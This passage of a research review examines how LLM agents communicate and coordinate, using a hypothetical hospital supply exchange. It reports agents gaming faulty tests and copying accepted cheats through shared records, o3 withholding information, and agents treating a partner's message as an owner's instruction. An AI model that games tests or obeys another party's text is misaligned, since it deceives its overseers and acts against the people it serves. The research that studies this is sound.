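In these tests, a program copied the chosen facts into the messages, so no agent could misquote one. The results therefore cover what agents send and how they use what they receive, but not the errors that rewording adds.

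### Does ordinary language always lose something?

According to Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, agents that rely on ordinary language unavoidably lose some information when they communicate. A language model's internal state is a long list of numbers, h, which the model converts into a text, f(h). Many different states can produce the same text, so a receiver can only form an estimate, ĥ, of the original state. Zhou and colleagues add up the squared errors, ‖h − ĥ‖², over all rounds of communication and conclude that the total can't reach zero.

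They are right that a text doesn't determine the state that produced it, but the same is true of any message made of discrete symbols, including one in FIPA's language. More importantly, B doesn't need to reconstruct the internal state of A's agent. It needs to know that A wants 40 boxes on Wednesday unless the depot delivers first, and many different internal states could produce that sentence without changing what B should ship. In the sensor example, too, a single percentage reveals very little about an agent's internal state, yet the final decision is no worse for it.

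The total error can also grow without messages getting steadily worse. If every round has the same small error, the total after ten rounds is ten times that error, even though the tenth message is as accurate as the first. In Zeng's chains with the stronger model, four of the five formats lost little or nothing after the first rewriting.

The argument is stronger when the receiver needs something that is hard to put into words, such as every alternative the sender considered and how likely each seemed. Zhou and colleagues want future models to exchange internal states directly. But that requires access to both models' internals, which companies that deal with each other through text rarely have. People also couldn't read such messages, and Zhou and colleagues accept that ordinary language is hard to replace for monitoring and debugging.

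### When a message works as an instruction

Classical designers assumed that the receiver of a message still controls its own decisions. In their lecture slides, Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) note that a speaker generally can't force a hearer to accept a desired mental state. Under FIPA's definitions, an agent is free to ignore a request. In Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk, a message can change what the receiver believes, but not its payoffs or how it chooses an action.

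The design of an LLM agent doesn't guarantee this separation. The model receives its owner's instructions and the partner's latest message in the same prompt, and developers have trained it to follow instructions in ordinary language. Suppose B's agent writes, "Ship your whole stock today." A's agent should take this only as evidence of what B wants, but it might respond as if its own hospital had written it. Training a model to put its owner's instructions first makes this mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out.

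When LLM agents exchange messages in ordinary language, we can no longer assume that a message affects only the receiver's beliefs and leaves its goals and decision rule fixed. Several earlier results rely on this assumption. A classical receiver can ignore a worthless message and be no worse off, and a trust formula can give an unreliable witness's report almost no weight. But if an LLM agent reads the report, the wording may still influence its decision, whatever weight the formula gives. Lorè and colleagues found a mild effect of this kind when they replayed recorded games. Even unrelated text in place of the partner's message made Qwen less likely to change its move.

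A builder can restore the assumption for routine messages by having a program extract only the fields the agent needs, such as the product and the quantity. The number in a quantity field may be false, but the agent is unlikely to mistake it for an instruction from its owner. However, the program also discards anything that B could explain only in a sentence, such as A's condition about the depot.

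### Talking to strangers

Fixed languages didn't let unfamiliar agents talk to each other reliably either. KQML split into dialects, and agents from different developers often couldn't understand one another. *Beyond Self-Talk* (Yan, Zhou et al., 2025) adds that classical agent languages were poorly suited to open-ended tasks because their vocabularies were limited and their parsers brittle. An agent that receives a FIPA message with unfamiliar terms can reply *not-understood*, the only message type that every compliant agent must support.

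Two agents that have never met have no agreed code for arbitrary signals. Ten signals can be paired with ten products in 10! (about 3.6 million) ways, and the agents don't know which one to use. Ordinary language gives them a shared starting point, so LLM agents from two companies can discuss a late delivery, a substitute product and a partial refund even if no designer planned for that combination.

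The flexibility of ordinary language makes misunderstandings harder to notice. A classical program stops or reports an error when it can't parse a message, but an LLM agent can nearly always find some interpretation, and it may act on the wrong one without asking for clarification.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how models connect to tools and data, and the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) standardises how agents exchange messages. As Zhou and colleagues describe them, such protocols structure message formats, turns in a dialogue and the functions an agent can call, but still depend on ordinary language for the content. They let B's software receive and parse a message from an agent it has never dealt with, but they don't specify whether "we should be able to manage 40 boxes" is a promise, or what B owes A if the boxes never come. The relay's message about the depot delivery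 could follow every formatting rule and still lead B to ship 40 boxes that A doesn't want.

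## Do results from small games predict larger working systems?

Most of the experiments so far used one or two prompt wordings, a few models and small groups of agents. Someone building the hospitals' trading system would write different prompts, probably use a newer model, and give the agents much more to do than choose between two moves. A result is useful to that builder only if it still holds after these changes.

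### The same game in different words

In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had copies of a model play each other in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, running 30 games per condition. The prompt told each agent to maximise its long-term payoff, look for patterns to exploit in its opponent, and stay competitive. They wrote this persona as two sentences of prose, a bullet list or a small table. In separate tests, they changed the description of the moves and the layout of the history. The results table shows how many percentage points each change moved the cooperation rate.

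| Change to the prompt | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona as a list, not prose | −77.7 | −1.3 | −35.7 | −75.2 |
| Persona as a table, not prose | −14.3 | −7.7 | −36.0 | −1.2 |
| Moves described in moral terms | +0.8 | +2.2 | −9.0 | +19.3 |
| Moves described as risks | +3.3 | −6.7 | −7.5 | +4.7 |
| History as sentences, not a table | +0.2 | +0.5 | +9.0 | −6.2 |

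GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds when its persona was written as prose and in 23.0% when it was written as a list. The prompt announced that the game would last ten rounds, so theory predicts defection from the start. A researcher who tried only one format would have concluded either that GPT-5.2 defies the theory or that it mostly follows it, depending on the format.

The layout itself seems to have affected how often GPT-5.2 cooperated. The wording also differed slightly, since the list made "Stay strategic and competitive" a separate instruction. But the table contained the same instruction, and GPT-5.2 cooperated in 97% of rounds with the table.

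Each model also played four simple programs, such as tit-for-tat. Switching from prose to the list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation with these programs by an average of only 27 points. Ye and colleagues conclude that interaction between LLM agents can amplify small differences. This is plausible, because each agent sees the other's past moves, so one defection can provoke another. But switching from prose to the table changed GPT-5.2's cooperation more against the programs (59 points) than against a copy of itself (1 point).

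There may be a simpler explanation. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, an earlier paper by the same team, reports that GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points a round more with the table than with the prose when it played a program that always cooperates. That is the largest gap possible, so it must have defected in every round with the table, including the first. Yet with the same table it almost always cooperated with its own copy. In the first round, an agent has no past moves to show which kind of partner it has. If the set-up was the same in both papers, the prompts for the two kinds of game probably differed in some other way too.

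The team also simulated 100 agents who post and reply on a social network, and measured how much they clustered with others who shared their opinion. In the May 2026 paper, showing GPT-5.2 agents ten posts instead of five increased clustering, while making agents active more often had no significant effect. In the October paper, the same two tests gave the reverse result. Both papers used 30 runs per condition. Some details of the set-up may have changed between the papers, but the researchers had warned that results can depend on such details.

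### The same game in different numbers

Rescaling the payoffs shouldn't affect play either, but *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* found that it does. The study used ten multipliers between 0.01 and 1,000, with prompts in five languages. Five models played against copies of themselves in 10,000 games of ten rounds. Each agent's prompt also included either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The last two columns show the increase in cooperation, in percentage points, when agents were told to be cooperative rather than selfish.

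| Model | Lowest cooperation at any scale | Highest | Effect of "cooperative", payoffs up to 1 | Effect of "cooperative", larger payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

Grok was the least cooperative of the five models at one payoff scale and the most cooperative at another, so a benchmark's choice of units could determine Grok's ranking. The largest changes came at the smallest scales, where payoffs were fractions such as 0.06. An agent that trades whole boxes may be less affected.

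Qwen cooperated with its partner 7% of the time when told to be cooperative and 80% when told to be selfish. The prompt described a criminal interrogation and called the moves Option A and Option B. The researchers suggest that some models took "cooperative" to mean helping the police, which here meant betraying the partner. If so, these figures reflect how Qwen interpreted the story more than its willingness to cooperate.

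The effect of scale also depended on the language. In English, Grok's cooperation varied by 85.5 points across the scales. But the Arabic and Chinese prompts mistakenly told agents to maximise a reward, when the numbers were penalties and lower was better. An agent that took this literally would prefer the higher numbers, which would make the cooperative option the selfish one. Differences between these languages could therefore come from the faulty instruction. Comparisons between scales within one language avoid this problem because the instruction stayed the same.

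Absolute cooperation rates and model rankings clearly change with wording and scale, but the direction of an effect sometimes stays the same. Presenting the persona as a list lowered cooperation in all four of Ye and colleagues' models, although the drop ranged from 1 to 78 points. Moral wording did not consistently raise or lower cooperation. Lorè and colleagues' finding that messages make play steadier is better supported than most, because it held in most combinations of model, game and story.

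In the scaling experiment, all five models tended to repeat their own last move more than they responded to their partner's, whereas tit-for-tat copies its partner's last move. However, part of this pattern could arise because agents with different personas settled into different habits.

A stable result can still depend on an instruction that nobody varied, such as the accuracy instruction in the retelling experiments. The proposal to measure agents' properties through many different tasks is partly meant to avoid this problem.

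### How working teams fail

Researchers can look in working systems for the problems that the theory describes. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,642 *traces*, or complete records of runs, from seven frameworks for building teams of LLM agents. One of these, ChatDev, imitates a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive, programmer and reviewer. The researchers read 150 traces closely to develop a list of 14 failure types, then used a language model to apply the list to the full set.

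Of the failures identified, 44.2% came from the system's design, for example when agents disobeyed the task specification or repeated steps. Another 32.3% came from misalignment between agents, such as one ignoring another's input or not asking for clarification. The other 23.5% involved checking, such as when a team stopped too early or approved a wrong answer.

So about a third of the failures concerned coordination in the narrow sense. Other papers give higher figures from an earlier, smaller version of the study. La Malfa and colleagues cite 37%, which was the share for misalignment between agents in that version. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov attribute 79% to "specification and coordination issues", a figure that also includes the share for system design. They also write that such systems fail "in production" 41–87% of the time, but Cemri and colleagues' traces came from coding, mathematics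 and general-purpose tasks that researchers had set.

Giving ChatDev's agents better role descriptions and letting work return to earlier stages improved its results by up to 15.6%. Cemri and colleagues considered this gain too small to make such teams of agents reliable.

These shares need to be read with care, because a failure type can be common without causing many runs to fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) later applied the same list to its own agents and found repeated steps in 71% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs, but also in 59% of its successful ones. Incorrect checking was much more closely tied to failure, appearing in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The labels also depend on who applies them. In *MAESTRO* (2026), language models acting as judges disagreed about why a run had failed, even when given the same final response and correct answer.

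*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classified 3,211 failed runs. Any 50 of them contained all six main categories of failure, but some of the 26 detailed types, including poor information sharing, were extremely rare. That contrasts with Yadav and colleagues' experiment, where OpenAI's o3 withheld information it could have shared without any loss to itself. Withholding may be uncommon in ordinary teams, or it may be hard to spot in a trace, because a judge has to notice that a message is missing.

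Cemri and colleagues' frameworks also differ from the hospitals. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), the agents in those frameworks share a coordinating program and a workspace. When agents have separate owners and keep their own records, some of the 14 failure types can't occur, such as losing the shared conversation history. But new failures appear. An agent may never discover that another agent has the ability it needs, or may discover it only if its request happens to use the right words. The hospitals would face these problems before incentives became an issue.

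### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Traces can show that a failure happened, but finding the cause usually takes an experiment. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, with the designs and predictions fixed in advance. The agents solved programming problems in which one test accepted only a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. The study counted an agent as cheating if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer.

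When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Of the agents who saw a cheat labelled "accepted" in that record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of agents whose record contained only honest work.

We can compare this with two classic models of how behaviour spreads. In the first, individuals copy success. A common version, the *Fermi rule*, gives the chance that A copies B as

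1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(π<sub>B</sub> − π<sub>A</sub>)</sup>),

where π<sub>A</sub> and π<sub>B</sub> are their payoffs and β sets how strongly payoffs matter. With β at 1, an agent earning 3 copies one earning 5 with a probability of 88%. If they earn the same, the chance is 50%.

The "accepted" label increased copying, as would be expected if agents copy success. Telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. But agents also copied cheats that had earned nothing. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Agents that copied only success would have had no reason to prefer a rejected cheat to rejected honest code.

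In the second model, behaviour spreads like an infection, and each exposure has the same independent chance of passing it on. Vaid varied how many accepted cheats were in view. The last column below shows what this model predicts for three cheats, given the measured effect of one.

| Model | No cheats in view | One | Three | Three, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
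| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% | 89% |

Seeing one example of cheating had most of the effect, and further examples added less than the infection model predicts. This may be because some agents, or agents on some problems, were easy to persuade, while the rest resisted however many examples they saw. The results also don't fit a model in which an agent cheats only after seeing several others do it.

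Vaid interprets the results as social influence, with acceptance serving as permission. Two details suggest that the agents were also learning a method and resolving a conflict in their instructions. When the record presented the cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents still repeated it, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate. Among agents with no cheat to look at, 4 of 68 cheated. That rose to 30 of 68 when the agents read that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, which honest code couldn't do.

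### From small teams to 256 agents

The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, and each agent saw its six neighbours' latest code without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Cheating by the others rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time.

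The gap between 44% and 2% probably overstates the effect of having a cheating neighbour. Once cheating had begun to spread, cheating neighbours were no longer randomly assigned, and a problem that tempted one agent would have tempted those nearby. The experiments with planted records are better evidence of causation. In classic models, behaviour that an agent can pick up from a single contact spreads further through random links than through tight clusters. Cheating was likewise more common in random networks (34%) than in clustered ones (26%), but the experiment was too small to tell whether the pattern holds.

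The cheating habit carried over to a second problem mainly within a single conversation. There, agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the second problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents who hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. When the networks of 256 agents moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

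The timing of warnings mattered. When an honest agent warned the team chat about a cheat with no label, 20% of agents cheated, but 82% did if the cheat had been accepted into the record before the warning. Running hidden tests before accepting any work would therefore help more than warning agents afterwards.

One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another team found Claude Opus 4.7 copying such cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A builder therefore couldn't assume that every Claude model would behave like Opus 5.5, or that the result would hold after an update.

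### Buying from whoever answers first

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested what happens when offers arrive one after another, which none of the games so far did. In its simulated market, assistant agents search for services and businesses send them proposals. The assistants strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first proposal. In one scenario, GPT-4.1 was the least biased model, choosing the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. A business's place in the search results mattered much less than how early its proposal arrived.

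An agent loses nothing by taking the first offer when all the offers are equally good, but the habit becomes harmful when they differ. If hospital A asks three suppliers for gloves and accepts the first reply, the others gain nothing by offering a better price or fresher stock. A reputation system would help little, because A would never compare the suppliers' records. In a prisoner's dilemma, both agents move at once and see all the payoffs in a table, so even a perfect score there doesn't show whether an agent would wait to compare offers.

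The results of market experiments also depend on the goals their agents are given. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) tells every DeepSeek-V3 trader that it has no loyalty to the others and should maximise only its own utility. All the traders run on the same model, and only the market's rules change. This makes it easier to attribute any cooperation to the rules, but in a real market the agents' owners would choose both the models and the goals.

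Real agent markets aren't yet much use for testing whether results from small games predict larger working systems, because few of the registered agents that Xiong and colleagues examined had a valid listing with a declared service.

### Teams that know more than their rivals

Suppose a hospital wants to predict whether demand for gloves will be high next week, and a forecast is right 70% of the time. One agent with one forecast is right 70% of the time. A team of three agents, each with its own independent forecast, takes a majority vote and is right

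0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%

of the time. It would be easy to credit teamwork with the extra 8.4 points. But a single agent that received all three forecasts and followed the majority would also be right 78.4% of the time. The team did better because it had more information.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov base their criticism of published comparisons on a proof by Ao and colleagues (2026) that when two designs differ in both organisation and information, one can't tell from their results which difference was responsible. A fair test would give the single agent the same material and the same allowance for messages.

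Nechepurenko and Shuvalov ran their own comparison of five ways to organise agents. They kept the model, tools, prompt template and maximum answer length the same, and turned web search off. The test questions came from 100 prediction markets that had all settled after the model's training data ended. The designs were not fully matched, because those that made more calls could still use more computing overall. Three of the researchers' five advance predictions came true, but no two designs differed significantly after correction for the number of comparisons. A study that removes the information advantage may need far more than 100 questions to detect any difference that remains.

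Testing parts separately doesn't avoid the problem, because the parts can interact. In *When Jev Helps and Hurts* (2026), researchers delegated some of the decisions of a GPT-5.4 mini agent doing household tasks in a text-based simulation. The agent succeeded 79.9% of the time without delegation. Delegating the decision about what to do with an object it was holding lowered this to 77.6%, while delegating the search for objects raised it to 89.6%. Delegating both raised it to 97.0%. But when the researchers delegated search and decisions about picking things up, the agent succeeded 82.1% of the time, less often than with search alone. In one task, it reached the right desk but repeatedly declined to take the alarm clock it needed.

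This makes it difficult to predict a group's behaviour from properties measured separately. Even within a single agent, a change that looked harmful on its own was useful in combination.

### What each kind of study can establish

| Kind of study | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | What agents can or can't achieve if they meet the assumptions | Whether LLM agents meet them |
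| Small game with one prompt | That one change affected one model in that setting | How often the model cooperates elsewhere |
| Robustness audit | Which results depend on details that shouldn't matter | Whether a stable result holds in real work |
| Failure records | Which problems occur | What caused them, and how other kinds of system fail |
| Controlled team or market | What a rule or message does to a larger group | How agents behave with other tasks, owners and stakes |
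| Information-matched comparison | Whether the organisation itself helps | Whether the same design suits another task |

The amount of checking should depend on the claim. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims* recommends little checking for a study that only explores a possibility, more for one that explains why something happens, and the most for one that recommends a policy. Thirty games with a single prompt might be enough to suggest that the hospitals try contracts. Before relying on contracts, the hospitals should replay past orders with and without them, using their own models, several versions of the prompts, and the same records for the agents each time. They would also need to repeat the test whenever either hospital changed its model.
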